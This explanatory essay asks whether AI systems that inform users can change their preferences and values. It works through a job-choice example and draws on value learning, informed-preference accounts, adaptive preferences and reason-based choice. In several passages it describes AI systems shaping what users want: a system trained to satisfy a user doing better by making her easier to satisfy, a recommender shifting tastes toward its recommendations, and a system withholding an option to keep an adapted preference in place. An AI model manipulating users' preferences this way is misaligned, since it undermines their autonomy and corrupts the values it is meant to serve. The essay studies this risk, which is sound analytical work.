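# Whether AI systems that inform users can change their preferences and values

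## Preferences, values and three ways information can act on them

People ask AI systems which jobs, treatments or products are open to them, and what to consider when choosing among them. The answers change what people believe. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether information can also change what people want, or the general standards by which they judge. The question also matters in practice to engineers working on value learning, a family of methods in which an AI system infers what people want and then acts on the result. The system's own answers could change what people want while the system is still inferring it.

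A small example helps distinguish the possibilities. Mira is choosing between two jobs. She cares equally about pay and free time, so she scores each job out of 10 on both and gives each score a weight of 0.5. Job A gets 8 for pay and 4 for free time, which comes to 6. Job B gets 6 and 5, which comes to 5.5, so she leans towards A. She then discusses the choice with an AI system.

### Preferring, wanting and valuing

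A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. An evaluation differs from a belief about a matter of fact. It is subjective when it belongs to somebody, so "Mira prefers A" is a different claim from "A is better". It is comparative when it involves two items, whereas calling something "good" or "desired" involves only one.

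A desire, by contrast, has a single object. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) suggests treating a preference as a comparison between desires of different intensity. It is harder to say what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) starts with its usual effects. Someone who desires tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, keeps returning to that thought and judges tea a good idea. Theorists disagree about which of these effects is essential, and the answer affects what information can do to a desire.

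The most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. New facts can then change what a person does without changing the desire behind it. A rival theory is that to desire something is to believe it good, so convincing Mira that something is good would itself give her a desire for it. David Lewis argued that a version of this theory leads to inconsistencies within standard decision theory, and its defenders have responded with other formulations. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a person has a desire when the thought of something keeps occurring to her in a favourable light and directs her attention to reasons for it. If Scanlon is right, an AI system may come close to producing a desire just by repeatedly bringing up a consideration.

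A preference or desire is instrumental when a person wants something for what it leads to, and intrinsic when they want it for its own sake. Mira may want pay only for what it buys, but free time for its own sake. A desire can also be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep.

A value is broader than any of these. It is a lasting standard by which a person judges options across many situations. Schwartz (2022), summarising his psychological theory of ten basic values, describes values as beliefs linked to feeling that refer to desirable goals and that people rank by importance. One of the ten is self-direction, which belongs to a group of values that emphasise independence of thought, action and feelings. Mira's liking for job A is too specific to be a value. The importance she attaches to free time would be a value if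 it also guided where she lives and how she spends her holidays.

The weights in Mira's sum are value priorities, a still narrower concept. A value priority is the weight a person gives one value relative to others during a particular judgement. Schwartz uses "priorities" in a more lasting sense, for the order of importance that characterises a person, and the two can differ. On his account, a value influences action only when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context, so someone can hold a value for years and give it no weight in a particular judgement. He adds that the influence of values on everyday decisions is rarely conscious.

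### How value learning works

An AI system cannot observe a person's preferences or values directly. It works from elicited preferences, which are inferred from the person's choices, ratings or statements at a given time. Franklin and colleagues point out that people reason imperfectly and choose with limited time and knowledge, and that their answers to questions may be dishonest or depend on the wording. An elicited preference can therefore differ from an informed preference, which is what the person would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's idealised preferences.

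Value learning turns elicited preferences into a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a linear combination of known features, the same form as Mira's weighted sum. If *w* is her weight on pay and 1 − *w* is her weight on free time, she prefers A to B when 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) is greater than 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*), which holds whenever *w* is above one third. A learner that sees only that she picks A over B therefore can't tell whether she weights the two equally or cares only about pay. Many reward functions fit a single choice, and further choices narrow the set.

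In reward modelling, including the version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a model that gives the preferred output the higher score. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. In a common form of the model, the probability that a person picks X over Y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is X's score minus Y's. If Mira's totals were scores of this kind, the gap of 0.5 would mean that she picks A about 62 per cent of the time.

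Both methods first learn a reward function and then optimise for it, and the reward function usually stays fixed during optimisation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe existing alignment techniques in general as modelling human preferences with a single, static reward function. Whether this simplification is harmless depends on how the AI system's information affects Mira.

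### Three conversations with Mira

The system might correct a belief, tell her of a new option, or raise a new consideration.

| What the AI system tells Mira | Her weights | Job A | Job B | Job C | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | pay 0.5, free time 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | – | A |
| Job B's free time is really 8 | pay 0.5, free time 0.5 | 6 | 7 | – | B |
| Job C exists, with 7 for pay and 7 for free time | pay 0.5, free time 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 7 | C |
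| The jobs differ in independence: 2 for A, 9 for B | pay 0.4, free time 0.4, independence 0.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 | – | B |

**A corrected belief.** Mira had misread job B's holiday terms. With the right figure, B scores 7, and she switches to it without changing her weights. Her preference between the jobs has changed only because a belief has, and her informed preference was for B from the start. Similarly, someone who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities stops buying it after they stop believing that fluoride works.

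A value learner can still misjudge Mira's preferences. Suppose its data include B's actual free time, 8, but not Mira's belief that it was 5. It can account for her original choice of A only with a weight on pay above two thirds, so it infers that she cares more than twice as much about pay as about free time. Franklin and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result that an observer cannot determine both a person's preferences and her level of rationality without adding normative assumptions. Mira's mistake creates a similar ambiguity, because her choice of A fits either equal weights and a false belief about B's free time or a heavier weight on pay and a true belief.

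**Information can add a new option.** Mira learns about job C, which scores 7, so she takes it. She still prefers A to B. C beats A only if her weight on pay is below three quarters, so a value learner can now place that weight between one third and three quarters.

Sometimes, though, a new option reverses someone's choice between the existing ones, even if they don't take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. A natural explanation is that he learned something about his friend from the offer, in which case a belief has changed after all. But job C might affect Mira differently. Perhaps she had talked herself into not minding long hours because she thought every job had them, and learning about job C makes her mind them again.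 Her liking for A would then have been an adaptive preference, formed because she believed other options were out of reach.

**A new consideration.** The AI system mentions independence, meaning how far Mira would decide for herself what to work on and when. She had never considered it. Once she gives it a weight of 0.2, A falls to 5.2 and B rises to 6.2. She still weights pay and free time equally. The jobs were so close that a smaller weight on independence would also have put B ahead. If *v* is that weight and the other two share the rest, A scores 6 − 4*v* and B scores 5.5 + 3.5*v*, so B moves ahead once *v* passes one fifteenth, or about 0.07.

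This is the conversation that people dispute changed Mira's values. Her value priorities in this judgement certainly changed, since she gave independence no weight before and gives it some now, but it is much less clear that her values did.

Mira may have valued independence all along. Philosophers distinguish occurrent desires, which are playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire argues that standing desires are real because they help explain what people do. For example, a tea lover notices a new tin of tea on a kitchen counter because she already wants to know what tea there is. Similarly, if the word "independence" struck Mira at once, and if she had resented close supervision in earlier jobs, the AI system most likely reminded her of something she already valued. Schwartz's account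 also allows for this, since self-direction could be important to her even if it played no role while she compared salaries and hours. Some philosophers, however, hold that a standing desire is only a disposition to generate desires. They would have to say that Mira acquired a desire during the conversation, though it came from a disposition she already had.

Or she may want independence for the sake of something else. If she wants it because she thinks that closely supervised people burn out, the desire is instrumental and rests on a belief that could be checked. If she wants it as one way of living as she chooses, it is what philosophers call a realizer desire, because what she wants is an instance of an end she already has. It is fairly easy to explain how people form both kinds of desire, since they reason from what they already want.

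The remaining possibility is that she now wants independence for its own sake and did not before. How new intrinsic desires arise is far more controversial. Michael Smith has proposed that believing you would desire something if you were rational tends to generate an intrinsic desire for it. If he is right, an AI system could give someone a new intrinsic desire by changing what she believes, and it would be hard to separate informing her from changing what she wants. To count as a value, the desire would still have to outlast this job decision and show in later choices, such as her next flat or manager.

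All these readings give the same totals, 5.2 and 6.2, so the choice alone doesn't show which one is right. If a value learner knows only about pay and free time, no fixed weight fits both of Mira's choices, because her earlier choice of A implied a weight on pay above one third and her new choice of B implies one below it. Adding independence as a feature is not enough, because job B scored 9 on independence before anyone mentioned it, and someone with fixed weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would have picked B from the start. To fit both choices with one reward function, the learner also needs a model of what Mira had in mind each time.

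### Three views of what informing does

One view is that information changes beliefs but not values. Someone who holds this view will say that Mira already valued independence, or something that independence serves, and that she now sees more accurately which job suits her.

Learning about alternatives can also change what people want. People fit their wants to the lives they think they can have, so a person who discovers other possibilities may come to want different things, rather than just choosing better among the things she wanted before.

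According to the last of the three, a change of values requires both knowledge and the person's own initiative, meaning their part in starting and directing the change. Whether Mira comes to value independence after the AI system's remark depends on whether she takes it up, by thinking it over or trying it out. Franklin and colleagues discuss a related idea from Colburn, who objects to subliminal or unconscious preference change because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. His objection does not apply to self-induced processes such as learning and deliberate work on one's character. Colburn is concerned with which changes respect a person's autonomy, while the claim about initiative also concerns which changes of values can happen at all.

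The three views have different implications for value learning. If informing Mira only corrects her beliefs, her values can serve as a fixed target, and better information should make the learner's estimate of them more accurate. If informing her can change what she wants, the AI system's choice of what to mention helps determine the reward function it will later optimise, and a system trained to satisfy her could do better by making her easier to satisfy. If initiative is necessary, the learner has to distinguish a change that Mira made from a weight that rose briefly because of a chatbot's remark. In all three cases, the designers must decide which ranking the reward function should represent when Mira ranks the jobs differently before and after the conversation.

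## The view that information changes beliefs and leaves values as they were

If information changes only beliefs, and Mira ranks the jobs differently after a conversation, designers should use the later ranking, provided that what she learned was true. She would have applied the same standards with fewer mistakes. Economists and philosophers have both defended views like this, for different reasons.

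### Fixed tastes in economics

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and look for changes in prices or incomes when behaviour changes.

They use "price" in an unusually broad sense. In their model, people combine purchases with time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as enjoyment of music or social prestige. Each of these has a "shadow price", which is what the person must give up to produce a little more of it. That price can fall while the person's taste stays the same.

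The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write the listener's utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. M depends on the time the listener spends and on her "music capital", the skill she has gained from education and earlier listening. An experienced listener gets more appreciation out of an hour of music, so each unit of appreciation takes her less time and she consumes more of it, while the function U stays the same. Heroin works the other way round: past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so each unit takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly falls as it gets harder to produce, he takes more heroin while getting less euphoria.

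Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising comes closest to the case of an AI system that answers questions. They argue that advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, whereas John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that it creates wants. Suppose a buyer thinks that a £10 product yields one unit of prestige. If an advertisement convinces her that it yields two, the price of a unit of prestige falls from £10 to £5, and she may buy more without caring any more about prestige than before.

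Callahan objects in Mises Daily (2001) that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition, relabelling them as changes in consumption capital. They anticipated part of this complaint and pointed to predictions that differ from the usual ones. Their theory, for example, allows firms in perfectly competitive markets to gain from advertising, which the conventional theory rules out. They also accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. That is a reasonable defence of a research strategy, but it is weaker evidence about what goes on in Mira's head, because a modeller who describes the ultimate want broadly enough can redescribe almost any new desire as new knowledge or skill.

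The model also gives limited reassurance about AI systems, because even if a system can't change what people ultimately want, it can still mislead them about how to get it. Stigler and Becker allow the buyer's knowledge to be "real or fancied", so a false advertisement leaves her tastes unchanged, just as a true one does.

### What a fully informed person would want

People can get what they want and be no better off. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. For this reason, some philosophers hold full-information accounts, according to which what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts.

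Richard Brandt set out an influential version in 1979, and Peter Railton defended another in 1986. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes a related version by Richard Arneson. Arneson's version counts the preferences a person would have on her own behalf after ideally extended deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without reasoning errors.

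Railton asks what the informed person would want for her actual, less informed self. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes the account as holding that something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The informed self may want different things for herself and for her actual self, because their needs differ. A fully informed Mira would have no reason to read either employer's staff handbook, but she would want the actual Mira to read both.

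Even before the conversation, there were things Mira would have wanted if she had known more, so the AI system can help her find out what they are. But full-information accounts concern what is good for a person, and someone could accept one and still think that information causes new desires. To conclude that information leaves values unchanged, a defender has to add that a person's informed wants express standards she already had.

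David Enoch's 2005 criticism of idealisation shows why the addition matters. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a review of this debate by the essayist Gwern, quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. People check a watch's batteries because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no such reason to check. Likewise, if Mira's wants make things good for her, it is unclear why her informed wants should count for more than her uninformed ones. A defender can answer that her wants track her values, which exist independently of any one judgement, and that false beliefs make her wants track those values badly.

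Mira's third conversation fits this description, because one fixed set of weights can explain both of her choices. Suppose she gave independence a weight of 0.2 all along and assumed that the two jobs offered equal amounts of it. Independence then adds the same number to both totals, job A leads by 0.4, and she picks A. When the AI system gives her the real figures, job B moves ahead and she switches to it.

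### Informed preferences as a target for AI systems

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses what this view would mean for value learning. If preferences change only because people learn, each person still has a true underlying preference structure, which she may not know. An AI system can target that structure by trying to satisfy her informed preferences.

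To do so, the learner has to model beliefs and wants together. It considers many possible pairs of a reward function and a set of beliefs, and predicts what someone with each pair would probably choose. In the common "Boltzmann" model, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks what looks best to her. The learner calculates expected utility from her beliefs, even where they are false. It then gives more probability to the pairs that predicted her actual choices. When the system later acts for her, it keeps the inferred reward function and replaces her beliefs with the facts. This lets it attribute Mira's first choice to a misread holiday allowance instead of a love of money.

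Several methods fit this view. Evans and colleagues (2016) model people who are ignorant or inconsistent, and Reddy and colleagues (2018) infer from behaviour what people believe about how their environment works. Chan and colleagues (2019) model a robot assisting a person who is still learning which option gives the highest reward.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much an observer can infer about someone who is still learning. One example is a recommendation system whose user tries several genres before deciding that she likes thrillers best. In their model, the learner acts repeatedly and sees the reward after each action. The observer sees only the actions and has to estimate the reward function from them. Their results depend on how the learner behaves.

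| What the predictor tries to recover | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Conjectured |
| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann chooser with the true rewards would pick each option | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The reward of every option | Impossible in general | Possible, with an error bound |

A learner is "no-regret" if her average loss per round, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The predictor can guess that her best option is whatever she did last time, so its loss in each round after the first equals her loss in the round before. If rewards are between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most hers plus 1 for the first guess. For example, if her total loss is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, the predictor's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per round. When the learner moves between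 different situations, the predictor copies her last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

The same copying does not show how the learner ranks everything else. Suppose someone always picks the first of two options. This choice is optimal whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both ½, and her behaviour is identical in the two cases however long the predictor observes her. Because the two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, the predictor's error must average at least 0.35 per round on at least one of them.

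A Boltzmann learner reveals more about her preferences because she sometimes takes options she likes less, and does so more often the closer they are to her favourite. The predictor counts how often she chooses each option and converts the frequencies into rewards. If she picks A 62 per cent of the time and B 38 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.49. Dividing this by β, which the predictor has to know, gives the gap between their rewards, so the gap is 0.49 if β is 1 and half that if β is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the predictor's grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks. The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option, and it weakens when she rarely chooses one of them.

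The difference matters because an AI assistant that knows only Mira's favourite job can't advise her if the employer withdraws the offer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly say that designers may need reward functions that still lead to good behaviour in a new environment.

These theorems show what an observer could learn if the view were true. They can't show that it is true, because they all assume a single reward function that stays fixed while the learner discovers it. The Boltzmann results also assume that her estimates get closer to that function over time. The predictor only observes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what it could gain by acting through the learner. Their guarantees therefore don't extend to a system whose answers help determine what she tries next.

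### Whether choices show what changed

Another explanation fits Mira's choices as well as the fixed-weights one. She may have had a fair idea of how much independence each job offered but not cared about independence until the AI system brought it up.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that people act to *minimise* the satisfaction of their preferences. Someone who scores A at 6 and B at 5.5 and picks the higher score chooses A, as does someone who scores them at −6 and −5.5 and picks the lower. In the same way, flipping the sign of every score and reversing the rule for choosing leaves all behaviour unchanged.

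Nobody takes the minimising shopper seriously, and learners can use evidence other than choices. A researcher could ask Mira how much independence she thinks each job offers before telling her anything. Her history would also help, for example if she once took a pay cut to get away from a controlling manager. Using this evidence still requires assuming that she answers honestly and remembers reliably, but those assumptions are much easier to defend than a general claim that values never change.

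The objection also means that Mira's choices can't prove either that her values stayed the same or that they changed. But for designers, assuming that values are fixed carries the greater risk. A learner built on that assumption will attribute every surprising choice to a new or corrected belief, so it will miss any change in values.

### Whether one person could take in all the information

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable. To compare two lives, the idealised adviser has to know what each is like. Gwern reconstructs the difficulty as a series of cases. If she hasn't lived a life, she may lack information that she could get only by living it. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, she brings to each one knowledge that someone who had lived only that life would lack. A celebrated musician who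 later tries village life will not experience it as a lifelong villager does, and living the two lives in the opposite order might change the adviser's verdict. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts may conflict, and none will be based on everything she has learned.

Sobel's deeper objection, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that the limitations the account assumes away help shape how people come to value things at all. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about them all at once. She offers examples meant to show that the idea of full information is incoherent. Loeb (1995) concludes that philosophers should abandon the approach.

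Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires the adviser never to make a mistake, a standard no moral theory could meet. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, proposes that the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but imprecise, much as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that an adviser has to see a life from the viewpoint of the person living it to assess it.

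These replies work well for ordinary advice. Mira can find out how much holiday job B offers without living two lives, and a roughly correct ranking is enough for her. The replies give less support to the idea that there is a single informed ranking for a value learner to find, because if two equally well-informed versions of Mira disagree, an accurate learner would have two rankings to find.

Voorhoeve describes such a case, in which a struggling artist may become a successful banker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the artist rates his present life at 0.8 and life as a banker with a banker's tastes at 0.3, because he doesn't want to become someone who sees no value in art. Once he is a banker, he will rate that life at 1. Voorhoeve stipulates that both ratings come from ideal, fully informed deliberation and that the change involves no coercion or impaired thinking. If designers go by whatever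 preferences the man has at the time, the career change counts as an improvement from 0.8 to 1, and the artist's wish to stay an artist is ignored. Using the artist's preferences throughout would mean judging the later banker by values he no longer holds.

Voorhoeve also explains why some changes of preference cause no such trouble. Someone who cares only about pleasure may switch from fish to steak, but she can still judge both meals by the pleasure they give her. Stigler and Becker explain changing tastes in music the same way, by identifying an underlying want that stays constant. This approach fails for people who, like the artist, care which wants they have. Voorhoeve notes that Brandt also thought changing preferences undermined the case for measuring welfare by satisfied preferences.

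Knowing in advance how one's preferences will change does not always help one decide. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Her future preferences give her no stable standard for deciding, even though she knows what they will be.

A defender can point out that none of these people changed because of information. The artist might become a banker through the company he keeps, or as time passes. These cases are therefore consistent with the narrow claim that informing people doesn't change their values. But a value learner needs a fixed target, whatever causes the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution because, when values change by drift or deliberate effort, the new preferences are no more informed than the old ones.

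### Experiences that descriptions cannot convey

Shemmer argues that what a person's fully informed self could reasonably want them to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to them. The philosopher L. A. Paul has made the best-known case that some things can't be conveyed. She argues that people usually have to undergo a wholly new kind of experience to learn what it is like, and so how much they value it. Having a child is the standard example. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. It can also be personally transformative, meaning that it changes what the person values.

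In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks what AI systems can add to decisions of this kind and to more ordinary ones. He makes the generous assumptions that people are rational and that the AI draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist. His standard is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

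In what Villiger calls easy choices, people can in principle rank all the options themselves, and AI helps them do so faster and more accurately. Someone wondering whether to try shellfish can learn that the chance of an allergic reaction is roughly 3 per cent. An AI system can also reveal options they had missed, or ask questions that help them see what they value. Most of this fits the view that information leaves values unchanged. The exception Villiger gives is a film recommender, which can improve its predictions by shifting people's preferences towards what it recommends, since repeated exposure tends to increase liking.

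He argues that AI can't do the same for transformative choices. A system that learns from people's choices can't infer their preferences, because people facing a transformative choice don't know which option is best for them. Parents could be asked how much they value parenthood, but their answers can't be compared directly because different people's utility scales have no common zero or unit. Mira can't interpret another person's score of 70 until two points on that person's scale are matched to two on hers. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently.

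Some bioethicists have proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, which would use a patient's emails and posts to estimate what treatment she would want. Villiger replies that these data can predict her preferences only when combined with a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos will value parenthood more. That generalisation comes from other people, while one drawn from her own past choices would be specific to her but wouldn't be about parenthood. He is equally doubtful about a "digital twin" that simulates her as a parent, since it has never experienced parenthood.

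Several philosophers think that testimony from parents is good enough for a rational decision, and Villiger accepts that a choice can be rational even if it relies on a good deal of approximation. Someone can also accept Paul's claim about epistemic transformation and still hold that values stay fixed. A person may then have a definite informed preference about parenthood that nobody, including an AI system, can discover in advance. Personal transformation is harder to reconcile with the view that values stay fixed. If a parent's values differ from those she had before, someone has to decide how much weight to give each set. Villiger calls this a normative question that AI cannot answer.

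### Reasons that people create when they choose

Villiger, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, describes hard choices as those between options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they differ too much in kind to be equally good. His example is a choice between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth. More facts won't settle such a choice. Chang argues that a person can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it.

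An AI system can contribute to that reason. It might prompt the reflection that produces the reason, or write a sentence about pursuing truth regardless of practical use that the person recognises as a reason and adopts. In Villiger's view, the reason is then the person's own, because she identified and endorsed it. Simply going along with the system's verdict would not be enough.

If options can be on a par, talking to an AI system sometimes does more than uncover an existing preference. Defenders of fixed values could reply that such choices are hard only because people don't yet know enough about the options, which is one of the explanations Villiger lists. Behaviour is unlikely to show which view is right. Villiger observes that someone who commits to tennis, when tennis and soccer are on a par, will choose tennis next time, just as if she had always preferred it. Similarly, a value learner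 that first observes the new medical student after her decision will probably conclude that she always preferred medicine.

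## The view that learning of alternatives changes what people want

On this view, the options people know about help to shape what they want. Learning of an alternative could change what a person wants in several ways. She may have stopped wanting something because it seemed out of reach, never thought about the feature that makes an option attractive, or had no settled preference until she compared the options. Those who believe values are fixed can explain almost any new want as an old one that the person has only now discovered.

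### Wants that shrink to fit

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them and declares them too green. The philosopher Jon Elster uses this fable to challenge utilitarianism in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, a process Elster calls adaptive preference formation. Yet if satisfying wants is what matters, nobody harms the fox by keeping him from the grapes, because he doesn't want them.

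The fox wants the grapes but concludes that he can't get them. Wanting what he can't have is frustrating, so he comes to think less of them without deciding to. If someone brings a ladder, he no longer believes the grapes are out of reach. What happens next depends on what had changed in him. If he had come to believe that these grapes taste sour, one bite would correct him, and he would have liked sweet grapes all along. A defender of fixed values can easily explain that case. But if he had stopped caring about grapes, he has no mistaken belief about their taste to correct, and the ladder might not make him want them again.

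*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) notes that Elster describes the troublesome cases as a change in the weights people attach to the attributes of options. For example, suppose Mira once gave free time a weight of 0.7 and pay a weight of 0.3 when comparing jobs. Then she decided that every job in her field had long hours, and she drifted to equal weights. On her old weights, job A scores 5.2 and job B scores 5.3, so she would have chosen B. On her new weights, A scores 6 and B scores 5.5, so she prefers A.

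The AI system now tells her about job C, with 7 for pay and 7 for free time. C scores 7 on either set of weights, so her choosing it doesn't show whether the news changed her weights. If the employer then withdrew C, she would pick B if the news had revived her old weights, but go back to A if it had only added an option. This test is imperfect, because she might adapt again once C was gone.

Adaptation matters most for people with few real options. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who writes that a person with little opportunity and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone from more fortunate circumstances. If a survey asked both people whether they had what they wanted, their answers could therefore make their lives look equally good.

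The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that adaptive preferences are a problem because they fail to match objective values. On her view, a woman who has stopped wanting an education is still missing something good, even if she doesn't feel its absence. Serene Khader also appeals to objective values, but adds that adaptive preferences arise from bad circumstances. She warns against being too quick to conclude that someone has them. Oppressed women may come to feel inferior and devalue education as a result, but many also compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth.

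### Adapted preferences as a target for AI systems

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applies Sen's point to an AI system that does whatever a person's behaviour reveals she prefers. People who have adapted to deprivation may want less because they mistakenly believe they have no right to hope for more. The system would then act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Gabriel concludes that even continuous alignment with revealed preferences would not guarantee an ethical or prudent outcome.

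Such a system could also help keep the adaptation in place. For example, it might learn Mira's adapted weights and show her only jobs that beat job A. Job D, with 3 for pay and 8 for free time, scores 5.5 on those weights, so she would never hear of it. On her old weights it would have scored 6.5, well ahead of both A and B. Because the system has estimated her current preferences correctly, it withholds an option that might have changed them.

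One remedy is to aim for informed preferences. Gabriel thinks this would avoid many errors caused by ignorance and poor reasoning, and might bring a system closer to what people really want. But designers would have to correct the preferences they observe, and fully informed people can still want to harm themselves or others. Asking what Mira would want if she knew more corrects for adaptation only if hearing about job C restores her old weights. Otherwise, her informed preference is as adapted as her actual one.

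Gabriel also considers a system that promotes people's interests, measured by such things as health, education and the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum emphasise. Such a system could try to help a deprived person even if she hadn't complained. He finds this approach incomplete, partly because it leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's. He proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

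### Considerations that start to motivate

Mira had never considered independence before the AI system mentioned it, so she hadn't given up on it. The model in Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2010) fits this case better than the fable does. In standard decision theory, people have fixed preferences over fully described outcomes, and new information changes only their preferences over actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In Dietrich and List's model, preferences over fully described outcomes can change too, depending on which properties of the options the person focuses on.

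Call the set of properties that currently motivate the person *M*. Someone who has had gallstones, for example, may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. For any two options *x* and *y*, the model says:

*x* is at least as good as *y* in state *M* if and only if {properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has}.

The symbol ≥ stands for the person's "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties instead of options. This relation stays the same when *M* changes.

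To apply this to Mira, say that a job "has" pay if it scores at least 7 for pay, and has free time or independence if it scores at least 5 for that attribute. Job A then has only pay, while job B has free time and independence. Suppose she ranks free time and independence together above pay, pay above free time alone, and free time alone above none of the three.

| What motivates Mira | What counts for job A | What counts for job B | Her preference |
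|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | Nothing | A |
| Pay and free time | Pay | Free time | A |
| Pay, free time and independence | Pay | Free time and independence | B |

The AI system's remark adds independence to *M*, and her preference switches from A to B. If a week later she is no longer thinking about independence, she prefers A again.

Dietrich and List derive the weighing relation from two conditions. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that have exactly the same motivating properties. The second is that if a new property starts to motivate her but neither of two options has it, her preference between them stays the same. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when a single weighing relation generates all the person's preferences, provided that the overlap between any two possible sets of motivating properties is also a possible set. So if the AI system mentions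 foreign travel, and neither job involves any, Mira's ranking of A and B should not change.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, discuss an apparent counterexample. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, but switches when thinking about Bordeaux wine gives him a more sophisticated attitude to food, although neither place serves wine. They reply that the sophistication of the food must have started to motivate him at the same moment, as a further reason. That may well be right, but anyone who can add an unobserved reason afterwards can protect the model from any result. Dietrich and List accept that testing it takes extra assumptions, such as which situations make which properties matter. Even the modest assumption that no more than three properties ever motivate someone at once limits her preferences to at most 2³, or eight, levels.

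They leave open what makes a property start to motivate someone. She may only need to have the concept, and so distinguish jobs with independence from jobs without it. Or she may need to understand what the property is like. A policy maker can know that an invasion leads to war and remain unmoved because he doesn't really grasp what war is like. Or the property may matter only while she attends to it. An AI system can easily supply a concept or direct attention, but it is harder to supply the understanding the policy maker lacks, so Mira might take in the remark about independence without being moved by it.

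Drawing attention to one consideration can also make people overlook others. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, which suggested that people who focus on the money may lose sight of the benefit to others. An AI system that opened every conversation about jobs with a salary table could narrow what motivates its users, even if every figure was true.

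Mira's switch could also be explained without any change in her values, if she simply learned something about the jobs. Dietrich and List give several reasons why information can't explain every case. Someone who learns by Bayes's rule must have given every relevant outcome some probability beforehand, so she can't have been unaware of it. She also never reconsiders a possibility once she has ruled it out, which makes it hard to explain people who switch back and forth as their situation changes. And a man whose preferences never changed would have no need to avoid bars for fear of what he will want inside. These arguments are strongest for people who switch back and forth or restrict their own future choices, but Mira switched only once, so either explanation fits her case.

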